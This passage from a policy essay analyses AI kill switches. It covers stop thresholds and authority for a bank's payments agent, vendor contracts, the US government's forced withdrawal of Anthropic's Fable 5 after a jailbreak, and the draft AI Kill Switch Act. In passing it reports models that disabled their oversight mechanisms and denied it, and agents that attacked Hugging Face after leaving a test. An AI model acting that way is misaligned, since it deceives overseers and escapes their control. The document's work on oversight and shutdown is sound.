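A stop needs less evidence when it would prevent more harm. If a fault could misdirect every payment, stopping the system would prevent 300,000 euros of harm an hour, and the month-end threshold would fall from 13.3% to 1.3%. The invoice alarm alone would then justify a halt, unless a check could confirm or rule out the fault almost immediately.

Irreversibility also lowers the threshold. The threshold is 13.3% if every wrong payment is a total loss. If the bank could recover half of the misdirected money, a stop would save only 15,000 euros an hour and the threshold would rise to 26.7%.

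By the same calculation, a bank shouldn't rely on a trigger at all if a fault could cost it more than 4 million euros in an hour. Even with no alarm, the probability of a fault in any hour is 0.1%. Above that loss, the threshold would fall below 0.1%, so by this rule the agent shouldn't be running. The bank would have to cap what the agent can transfer before letting it operate. Where people could be injured, the organisation shouldn't set the threshold from its own costs, and any credible sign of danger should permit a stop.

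### When a firm judges its own trigger

The organisation that decides whether a trigger condition has been met often has an interest in the answer. A manager whose results depend on the payments agent might set the limit at 20 unmatched payments in 100 instead of 5. A fault affecting 10% of payments would seldom push the count above that limit, and the manager could truthfully say that the agent had complied with the bank's rules.

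Perez contrasts this with chemical plants, where technical standards and operating licences set shutdown thresholds in advance. In his survey of AI laws, he found only two risk-based triggers that don't depend on the regulated firm's judgement, one in South Korea and one in Vietnam. Evidence from the system itself may be unreliable too. In experiments he reviews, models disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied doing so, though he notes that such tests are artificial and don't show how common the behaviour is.

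Developers have recognised part of this problem. Anthropic's scaling policy acknowledges that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being able to obscure evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence in response. Perez considers this a poor response to a system that can manipulate the evidence, and he is right that a stricter standard won't help if all the evidence passes through the system being assessed.

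The bank can deal with the conflict of interest by having its risk department set the limits and approve any changes. It can deal with unreliable evidence by using records that neither the agent nor its manager controls, such as suppliers' statements and confirmations from receiving banks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed independent evaluators who would work inside AI developers' laboratories, with the same access as employees and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but only voluntarily.

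Deployers are another source of evidence, because they see how a system performs in practice. Perez proposes giving them access to the provider's testing records. He would also have them report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time, whereas the EU's AI Act has them inform the provider first. The authority would have to investigate credible evidence from a deployer and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

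Employees may know about a danger before anyone outside does. California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A bank could give the same protections to the clerks who reconcile its payments, and treat any report from them as grounds for an immediate check.

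### Permission that lapses

Another remedy is to give the agent permission to run that expires unless someone renews it. The firm then has to produce evidence to keep the agent running, whereas under an ordinary trigger it can do so by ignoring the evidence.

Engineers have developed this idea furthest for AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence adds to the allowance, every authorised operation subtracts one, and at zero the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls. Each licence works only with a random number the circuit has just generated, so nobody can reuse an old one. Petrie chose this approach because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips in unknown places with no internet connection.

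His design is a proposal, but some commercial hardware already depends on a licence key, according to CNAS (2024), a US think tank. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) aims for a version that is quicker to deploy, which chip makers could ideally add to existing chips through a software update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving governments or international bodies control of the licences so that they could pause large-scale AI development.

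The bank's switch already renews a permit every minute, but this only proves that the connection works. The bank could add an allowance of 600 payments, about an hour's work, which a clerk renews after comparing 20 payments with the original invoices. The agent would stop if the clerk found an error or failed to renew the allowance. If a fault that neither alarm detects made 10% of payments wrong, this would limit the loss to about 30,000 euros. Because the allowance is based on payments rather than time, it would also run out sooner if the agent sped up, lasting only six minutes at 6,000 payments an hour.

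However, each check takes the clerk 40 minutes. With an allowance of 2,400 payments, she would need to check only twice in an eight-hour day, but the same fault could cost 120,000 euros before the allowance ran out. For chips, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection.

The payment system has to check the permit both when the agent makes the request and when the system sends the money. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent that prepares an action under a valid approval, and somebody revokes the approval while the action is pending. If the service checks only that the action's details are unchanged, the action still goes through. The bank's payments wait three minutes in a queue, so about 30 could go out after the permit had lapsed if the system didn't check it again at release.

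As Perez points out, this approach only partly solves the problem of self-judgement, because its value depends on who renews the permission and on what evidence. If the agent's manager can approve each renewal without checking any payments, the manager is still judging the agent.

### Failures that nobody listed

Fixed conditions can only catch failures that someone foresaw. Suppose the agent starts paying genuine invoices 60 days early. Every payment matches an invoice and goes to an approved account, so neither alarm sounds, but the bank begins to run short of cash. Adding more conditions helps only with failures that people can foresee, and each new condition adds false alarms.

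The procedure should therefore allow a stop even if no listed condition applies. The bank should name in advance a role whose holder may halt the agent if they reasonably believe that it is causing serious harm or is about to. Aviation regulators made a similar judgement in 2019 when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before investigators had established the cause.

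The officer should stop the agent first and then record what she saw, what she feared and which alternatives she considered, because a ten-minute delay to write a memo could cost 5,000 euros. Someone who doesn't manage the agent should review the record within a day.

The reviewer should judge the officer's decision by what she knew at the time. At month-end, an officer who sees a 20% chance of a fault and has no quick way to check is right to stop the agent, even though four out of five such stops will prove needless. If the bank reprimands her for the needless ones, she will wait for stronger evidence next time, and the threshold used in practice will rise above the written one.

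The officer should have discretion only to order additional stops. If she could also cancel a mandatory stop, she could explain away a serious alarm, as the staff at La Porte did. Her written reasons can improve the fixed conditions. After a stop over early payments, for example, the bank could add a limit on the amount the agent pays more than 30 days before the due date.

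## Deciding who may trigger the stop

So far, the payments agent's duty officer has held most of the authority to stop it, but the bank could give that authority to the chief risk officer, who is more senior, or to the clerks who reconcile payments, who may notice a fault sooner. Perez argues that the authority and the means to stop an AI agent often belong to different parties. Those with the legal authority to stop an agent may lack the technical means, the person best placed to see the danger may have neither, and those who profit from the agent may have little reason to interrupt it.

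Many organisations are unprepared for this decision. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, cite their firm's survey of 230 US banking professionals. About 72% named either kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Duffus and May's firm and Kiteworks both sell compliance or security products, so they benefit from such findings.

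### Five ways to assign the authority

| Who may stop the agent | Speed | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Exposure to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named executive | Slow if she is asleep or in a meeting | Knows the business better than the software | High if her results depend on the agent | Low; there is one login to protect |
| The duty officer | Fast | Trained on this agent | Moderate; her manager may resent a stop | Moderate; every officer has a login |
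| Any member of staff | Very fast if whoever sees the fault acts | Varies widely | Low for most staff | High |
| Two people together | Slow; both must be available | Two opinions | Low, unless both report to the agent's manager | Very low |
| An automatic rule | Seconds | Only what its designers foresaw | Depends on who set the limits | An attacker can feed it false data |

Duffus and May rightly warn that a committee tends to stall when speed matters most, so they favour a named individual. But the executive who is accountable for the switch doesn't have to operate it. The chief risk officer can answer to the regulator for a procedure that the duty officer carries out at 3 a.m.

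The duty officer is the best default, but research on human oversight gives reasons for caution. Perez reviews evidence that people defer to automated systems even when those systems are wrong, and that their attention fades when they monitor a system that rarely needs intervention. An officer who has watched an agent run without problems for six months is in that position. She may also become what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", a front-line worker who takes the blame for a system she doesn't control.

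An automatic rule avoids both problems, and Perez notes that certified flight-control systems can already override a pilot. But a saboteur could halt the agent without touching the switch by interrupting the bank's payment records for two minutes, which would trigger the rule about gaps in the log.

Letting everyone trigger the stop invites misuse. Perez cites the British train operator Greater Anglia, which recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. These caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Operators often can't find out who pressed a public button, but the bank's system can record who ordered a stop because every employee has a login.

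### The chance of reaching someone

Suppose the bank can reach each authorised person within five minutes with probability 0.9, and that one person's availability doesn't affect another's. The chance of reaching enough people in time depends on the rule:

any one of three = 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%

two of three = 0.9³ + (3 × 0.9² × 0.1) = 97.2%

two of two = 0.9² = 81%

If the bank can't reach enough people within five minutes, we assume that reaching them takes an hour. The extra 55 minutes cost 27,500 euros, which gives the following averages.

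| Rule | Enough people within five minutes | Average extra loss per fault |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 90% | 2,750 euros |
| Two of two | 81% | 5,225 euros |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 770 euros |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 28 euros |

Requiring two people to agree protects against misuse. Suppose each authorised person has a 1% chance per year of having their login stolen and used to stop the agent. If any one of three people can act alone, the chance of such a stop is about 3% a year. If two of the three must agree, the thief needs two logins and the chance falls to about 0.03%.

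For the payments agent, the two-of-three rule isn't worth its cost. A needless stop costs 1,500 euros, so a 3% yearly chance of one through misuse costs 45 euros a year on average. With one fault a year, the rule would save about 44 of those euros but lose about 740 through slower stops. To break even, the second opinion would also have to prevent about one mistaken stop every two years, and the quick check of 20 payments should already prevent most of those.

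If a needless stop costs 100,000 euros, requiring two of three authorised people to agree becomes the cheaper rule, because misuse would cost about 3,000 euros a year if any one of them could act alone. Requiring two of two is hard to justify for either system, since authorising a third person cuts the chance of failure from 19% to 2.8%.

These figures depend heavily on the three people failing independently of one another. If an outage of the bank's phone system cuts off all three in 2% of incidents, the failure rate for "any one of three" rises from 0.1% to about 2%. A cyberattack could disable the phones and compromise the agent at the same time. The three should therefore work in different places, and the bank should have a second way to contact them.

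### A low bar to stop and a higher bar to restart

People who write such procedures often propose letting one person stop a system but requiring more people and better evidence to restart it. This makes sense for the payments agent because a needless stop does far less harm than restarting a faulty agent. The officer also has to decide quickly on partial evidence, whereas the people considering a restart can usually wait for an investigation. Aviation regulators took this approach with the Boeing 737 MAX, grounding it early and then requiring a software change, new training and recertification before it flew again.

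Where an abrupt halt can cause an accident, as at a chemical plant or an oil refinery, only people who understand the process should be able to stop it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state's Department of Industrial Relations published a rule that lets any employee, including a contractor's, recommend a partial or complete shutdown, but gives the authority to order one to the qualified operator in charge of the unit. The employer must document both the recommendations and the shutdowns.

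Train alarms work in a similar way. Perez explains that on current British carriages the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

An AI system that adjusts patients' medication would need the same division. Any nurse should be able to raise an alarm and take over the care of her own patient, but a clinician who knows what will replace the system should decide whether to halt it for the whole ward. Leaving the system off may also be dangerous, so a slow restart is not necessarily the safer choice.

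Strict restart requirements can discourage people from stopping a system, even one that is safe to stop. If restart approval takes two eight-hour working days, a needless stop of the payments agent costs 12,000 euros instead of 1,500. An officer who knows this will wait for stronger evidence, so the approval needs its own deadline.

Since holding supplier payments for a few minutes endangers nobody, the bank can give its clerks more power than a refinery worker has. It could let any clerk hold the agent's payments in the queue until the duty officer decides what to do. A ten-minute hold costs about 125 euros in disruption and saves 5,000 if the agent is faulty.

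### The escalator at Davis station

The fatal escalator accident at Davis station in Somerville, on the Boston area's MBTA transit network, is the clearest case of a stop that everyone could use but nobody did. Steven McCluskey fell there at about five in the morning on 27 February 2026.

Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), drawing on NBC Boston and the Boston Globe, reports that more than a dozen people passed a man trapped by an escalator before an employee stopped it at 5:21. Two of them briefly tried to help, but neither pressed the emergency stop. The inspector on duty had started work at 4:45 and was doing the station's opening checks.

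Reports differ on who raised the alarm. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, a passer-by called the emergency services after about 18 minutes, and that call brought the staff. Infobae reports that nobody had called the emergency services when the employee arrived.

The video doesn't show why nobody pressed the button. The two people who tried to help weren't indifferent, but they may not have noticed the button or may have been unsure that they were allowed to use it. The others may each have expected somebody else to act. Perez also cites a study of public conflicts recorded on security cameras, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases, so a failure this complete is probably unusual.

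On 31 July 2026 the same escalator trapped a woman's clothing, but this time another rider pressed the stop button, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator’s Incident Resulting in Man’s Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this rider was just ahead of her. She escaped with a hand injury, and Perez reports that the escalator stopped after about two minutes.

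The MBTA had run a campaign about the buttons between the two accidents. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), a notice with photographs of nearby Porter station, also advised riders to note where the buttons are when approaching an escalator. The campaign may well have helped, but we can't tell how much from two accidents, especially since by July the death had been widely reported and the woman happened to have somebody directly in front of her.

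Publicising a stop can also invite misuse, a risk that other transit authorities have weighed differently. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator buttons, fearing that pranksters would injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing. For the bank, the benefits of publicity clearly outweigh the risk, because a needless stop does little harm and the person who orders it has to log in.

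### Making use more likely

Everyone with authority over the payments agent should practice using the control before they need it. A new duty officer can stop a test copy of the agent before her first shift to learn where the command is, what the screen shows and how long each step takes. Clerks need only a few minutes' practice with the hold.

Victorian railways combined the authority to stop trains with an explicit duty and the equipment to carry it out. Under the 1898 rule book that Perez consulted, everyone likely to be near an obstruction could place a danger signal on the line, and staff on duty had to carry warning charges for the track. If a train stopped on the line, the rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile to protect it, unless he reached a signal box first.

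The bank should likewise give one person on each shift the duty to respond, even if several others have permission. The calculation for "any one of three" assumes that whoever hears the alarm will act, but three people with permission and no duty may each leave it to the others.

**Deputies.** Davis station had an inspector on duty, but he was busy with other work. The bank's duty officer shouldn't have tasks that take her away from the alarm, and she needs a deputy on every shift, including nights and holidays if the agent runs then. If each is independently available 90% of the time, the bank will reach at least one of them 99% of the time. The deputy must be able to act without first trying to reach the officer, because spending five minutes on that would cost the bank 2,500 euros.

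**Protection for good-faith stops.** London's railway byelaws make it an offence to use an emergency system "without reasonable cause". That wording penalises pranks but not reasonable mistakes, and the bank can adopt the same standard. Nobody should lose pay, a bonus or a promotion over a stop that they reasonably believed necessary, even if the agent turns out to have been working correctly. The bank also shouldn't charge the cost of a stop to the officer's team, because a manager who would lose 1,500 euros from her budget has a reason to wait while the bank loses 500 euros a minute.

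Employment law offers only part of this protection. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court recognised a worker's right to refuse a task that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, but refusing a task doesn't stop the machine for anyone else. California's refinery rule adds a right to report hazards anonymously and requires employers to answer written reports within 30 days. Anonymous reports are useful for chronic problems, such as a manager who pressures officers not to stop the agent, but they are far too slow for a fault in progress.

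If the bank protects people who stop the agent and punishes those who don't, officers will lean towards stopping. That tendency suits the payments agent, but for a system that is dangerous to halt, the protection must also cover people who reasonably decide to leave it running.

### Dividing the authority with the provider

The bank can stop using the vendor's model, and the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to stop using them in some circumstances. But the bank can't stop the vendor from supplying the same faulty model to other banks. It can only report what it has seen, and Perez notes that reporting gives a deployer no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should trigger the stop when AI is embedded in business software. The vendor and the customer should each be able to stop what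 they control, and the contract should list what that is.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Perez points out that the article doesn't cover what the provider and suppliers owe each other when somebody has to stop the system.

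Voluntary cooperation is a poor substitute for a contract. After the Conficker worm began spreading across the internet in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers volunteered to work together to contain it, but one participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

According to Duffus and May, older software agreements typically don't give a bank the power to take a vendor's system offline. They recommend terms that require prompt notice of incidents, information about the model and its data, forwarding of complaints that suggest a fault, and notice when the vendor changes the model. The contract should also set response times. If the vendor ran the payments agent itself and took an hour to respond, the bank would lose 30,000 euros, compared with 2,500 if the vendor responded in five minutes.

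| Subject | Suitable term for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| The bank's stop | The bank may suspend its own use at any time, without giving a reason or paying a penalty |
| Response time | At any hour, the vendor blocks the bank's account within five minutes of a verified request and confirms that it has done so |
| Verification | The vendor accepts requests only from named officers and checks their identity by a second route, within a minute |
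| Faults elsewhere | The vendor reports a relevant fault at another customer within an hour |
| The vendor's own stop | The vendor may act at once to prevent serious harm and must tell the duty officer within five minutes; for a planned withdrawal it gives 90 days' notice |

A fee refund may not be enough to make the vendor meet these response times. If the vendor charges the bank 10,000 euros a month and refunds 10% for a late response, it loses 1,000 euros for a delay that may cost the bank 30,000. A better contract would link compensation to the bank's loss, up to an agreed limit, and let the bank test the vendor's emergency number. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, in which case it should make sure it can cut off the agent's access to its systems without the vendor's help.

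### When the provider stops first

The provider may also stop a model that a customer's essential service depends on. Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, only three days after releasing one of them, Fable 5, to the public. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply with the government's demand. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Few businesses can have depended on such a new model, but a contract promising a month's notice would not have helped those that did, because Anthropic could not have given that much notice.

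The bank's plan to have two clerks make the 60 most urgent payments an hour would work for an afternoon, but not for the 12 full working days that Fable 5 was unavailable. The other 540 payments each hour would add 4,320 to the backlog every eight-hour day. By the end, about 52,000 invoices would be waiting, and suppliers who gave 30 days' credit would soon expect their money. The bank therefore needs either a second model from another provider, already tested with the agent, or a plan to bring in many more clerks.

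Smaller companies are likely to have more trouble. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to rely on the same few frontier models, while large ones can afford a wider range. He recommends that organisations list the critical processes that use AI and the providers behind them. Gary Barlet of Illumio advises against unnecessary dependence on a single provider. Both work for security vendors, which may have a commercial interest in such advice, but keeping the list takes little effort.

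Customers shouldn't be able to veto the provider's stop. The provider may know of a danger that no single customer can see, and the bank's late payments don't justify leaving a dangerous model available to everyone else. But the provider should stop no more than the danger requires. A hospital or water company should tell the provider in advance which services depend on the model, and agree on an emergency contact who can warn staff to switch to the fallback.

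### The authority table

The bank combines several of these arrangements for the payments agent. Software triggers the mandatory stops whose conditions it can measure, clerks can hold payments, and the duty officer or her deputy can order any other stop without a second signature. The head of payments manages the agent and has an interest in keeping it running, so she can ask for a stop but can't block or reverse one. The bank keeps names and telephone numbers on a separate list, which the duty officer checks at the start of each shift.

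| Role | Permitted action | Condition | Deputy | People to notify | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Full stop | No payment records for two minutes; the agent tries to change its own permissions or spending limit; a payment request more than 30 seconds after a pause order | Duty officer, if the rule fails to act | Duty officer, her deputy and the on-call engineer | The measurement, the time and each completed step |
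| Any payments clerk | Hold the agent's payments in the queue | Reasonable belief that payments are going wrong | Any other payments clerk | Duty officer, immediately | The payment concerned and a one-line reason |
| Duty officer | Throttle, suspend a function or order a full stop; lift a clerk's hold | Any listed condition, or reasonable belief in serious harm that no condition covers | Deputy duty officer on the same shift, who may act at once | On-call engineer, vendor, head of payments and the clerks who run the fallback | The evidence, the time and the reasons, including reasons for not stopping |
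| On-call security engineer | Full stop | Confirmation that an outsider has used the agent's credentials or given it instructions | Second on-call engineer | Duty officer and head of security | Evidence of the compromise and the credentials cancelled |
| Chief risk officer | Full stop; no power to cancel a mandatory stop | Reasonable belief in serious harm, including a warning from outside the bank | Deputy chief risk officer | Duty officer, the board's risk committee and, where the law requires it, the regulator | The decision, its reasons and any warning received |
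| Vendor's duty engineer | Block the bank's access to the model, or suspend the model for all customers | A verified request from the bank for the first; serious danger in the model for the second | Second engineer on the vendor's shift | The bank's duty officer, within five minutes | Time of the request or discovery, time of the stop and the vendor's logs |

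## When a government may order a stop

If the vendor keeps selling a dangerous model, neither the bank nor the people the model might hurt can make it stop. A public authority could, if the law gave it the power. Perez points out that Congress has not passed a law that lets any official halt a running AI system. In June 2026, however, the US government used export controls to much the same effect.

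### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and replies that seem to involve help with a cyberattack. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

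Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive also mentioned it on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

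On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to the Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department formally ordered Anthropic to get approval before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

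Anthropic complied with the directive but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor software flaws, and that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

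*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a different account from the government's side, given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they turned to export controls only after the company refused.

Talks stalled within days, then resumed. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

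In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company adds that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

### Whether export law reached the models

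The legal basis became clearer on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in listed countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals of every country. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

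It is harder to say whether using a model counts as an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. According to the essay, the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

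Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. The essay responds that the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the original code.

Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the authority plausible. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop controlled items, so a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they clearly covered it. The published letter also weakens the theory because it restricts the two models and doesn't mention particular answers.

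Based on the published text, the order looks legally weak as applied to ordinary users and stronger as applied to foreign employees who handle the weights. No court has settled the matter. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company, asked a federal court to cancel the order. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The government could therefore send another company a similar letter, and the same doubts would apply.

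### What the jailbreak proved

The value of a stop depends on how much harm it prevents. If officials were worried about the specific flaws that Amazon's researchers had found, stopping Fable 5 achieved almost nothing, because an attacker who lost access to it could have switched to another model. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

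Officials may instead have feared that somebody would soon gain access to all of the model's capabilities, which is a better reason for concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The company also thought somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But testers had found none in thousands of hours before the release, and the Amazon technique was not a universal jailbreak.

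Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. One outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had given her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. The government published no technical findings to compare with her assessment.

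Both sides also lacked an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these. A shared scale would give governments a trigger they can check. But the companies that write it shouldn't also choose the score at which a government may act, because they would be setting the limits on their own systems.

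### Who lost access

Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to contain a jailbreak, because the technique works just as well for an American criminal. Even if Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users, the order would have left American criminals with full access while locking out foreign hospitals and some of the researchers who might have repaired the safeguards.

The restriction better fits a worry about who was getting Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, describe a quarrel over this. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and later added about 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

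If foreign access was the main concern, the government could have sought a much narrower stop. A few weeks earlier it had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic did so quickly. The eventual remedy for the jailbreak was also narrow: a classifier that targets one technique. Anthropic needed time to train the classifier, so it could not have replaced the stop on the first evening, but the government and Anthropic could have agreed from the start to make it the condition for ending the stop.

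### How the order ended

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. It sent technical staff to Washington and eventually promised the government early access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises build on earlier cooperation and may well be good policy. But Anthropic made them while the government controlled whether it could sell its best product, which is a strange way to set rules for a whole industry.

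A person familiar with the matter described the outcome to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Ten days before the order, the President had signed an executive order on advanced AI. Perez notes that it expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models and did not specify who may order a halt. He also reports that OpenAI, under protest, delayed its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the government's request, on the basis of voluntary agreements. A company that has just seen a rival lose its main product for 19 days may feel pressure to comply with such a request.

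### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill now before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would replace this improvisation with a statute. Its sponsors are Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Lieu introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. OpenAI had admitted two days earlier that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so he had not written it in response. The draft's main provisions are as follows.

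| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Required capabilities | Stop the model from producing output; end users' access; suspend a risky account, user or pattern of use; shut the system down |
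| Who may order a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Duties after an order | Preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm compliance, which the agency then verifies |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day for most violations, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |
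| Reconsideration | The company may petition within 48 hours; if the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the answer is no; the order stays in force meanwhile |
| Court review | The company may petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order |

The invented bank would not be covered, because it uses the vendor's model for its own payments and does not offer it to anyone else. The vendor probably would be, if it is large enough. Homeland Security would update both definitions every year, so the thresholds could change without another vote in Congress.

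The Secretary could order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count: sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage; a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

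This list is too strict because it requires an incident to have already happened. The government could not have used it against Fable 5, since nobody had identified any incident. Nor could it act on convincing evidence that a model was about to kill a hundred people, unless the model had already hidden something or escaped control. The list is also too loose, because loss of control has no minimum severity. A customer-service agent that pursued a goal of its own by giving every caller a discount would arguably qualify. The draft requires the ordered action to be proportionate, which should protect that agent's developer from a full shutdown, but officials would decide what is proportionate.

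The draft also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had already left, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. But OpenAI could argue that the test was still running, and lawyers should not have to settle that point during an attack. Adding a sentence to the bill that ends a test when a system reaches somebody else's computers would resolve this.

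The penalty amounts in the draft match those in news summaries, but they would affect companies very differently. At the maximum rate, a company that only just meets the revenue threshold would lose a full year's AI revenue in 25 days. For Anthropic, defying an order for 19 days would have cost at most $380 million, or about 0.04% of the $965 billion at which investors valued it in May. Against the largest developers, the power to ask a court for an order may matter more than the penalties.

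Another clause could undermine the duty to maintain a switch. A company is not in violation if a technical defect caused its failure to comply and it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose switch fails during an emergency and is repaired four weeks later. Such an allowance is reasonable for a late form, but much less so for the switch, which is the bill's main subject.

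**Duration.** The draft sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending one. A company that petitioned at the last moment would get its answer seven days after the order, with silence counting as a refusal. After that, how long the order lasted would depend on the court, and the draft sets a deadline for filing but none for a ruling. Only the company may petition under these provisions, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech would need another legal route.

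### California's vetoed bill and the Stop Rogue AI Act

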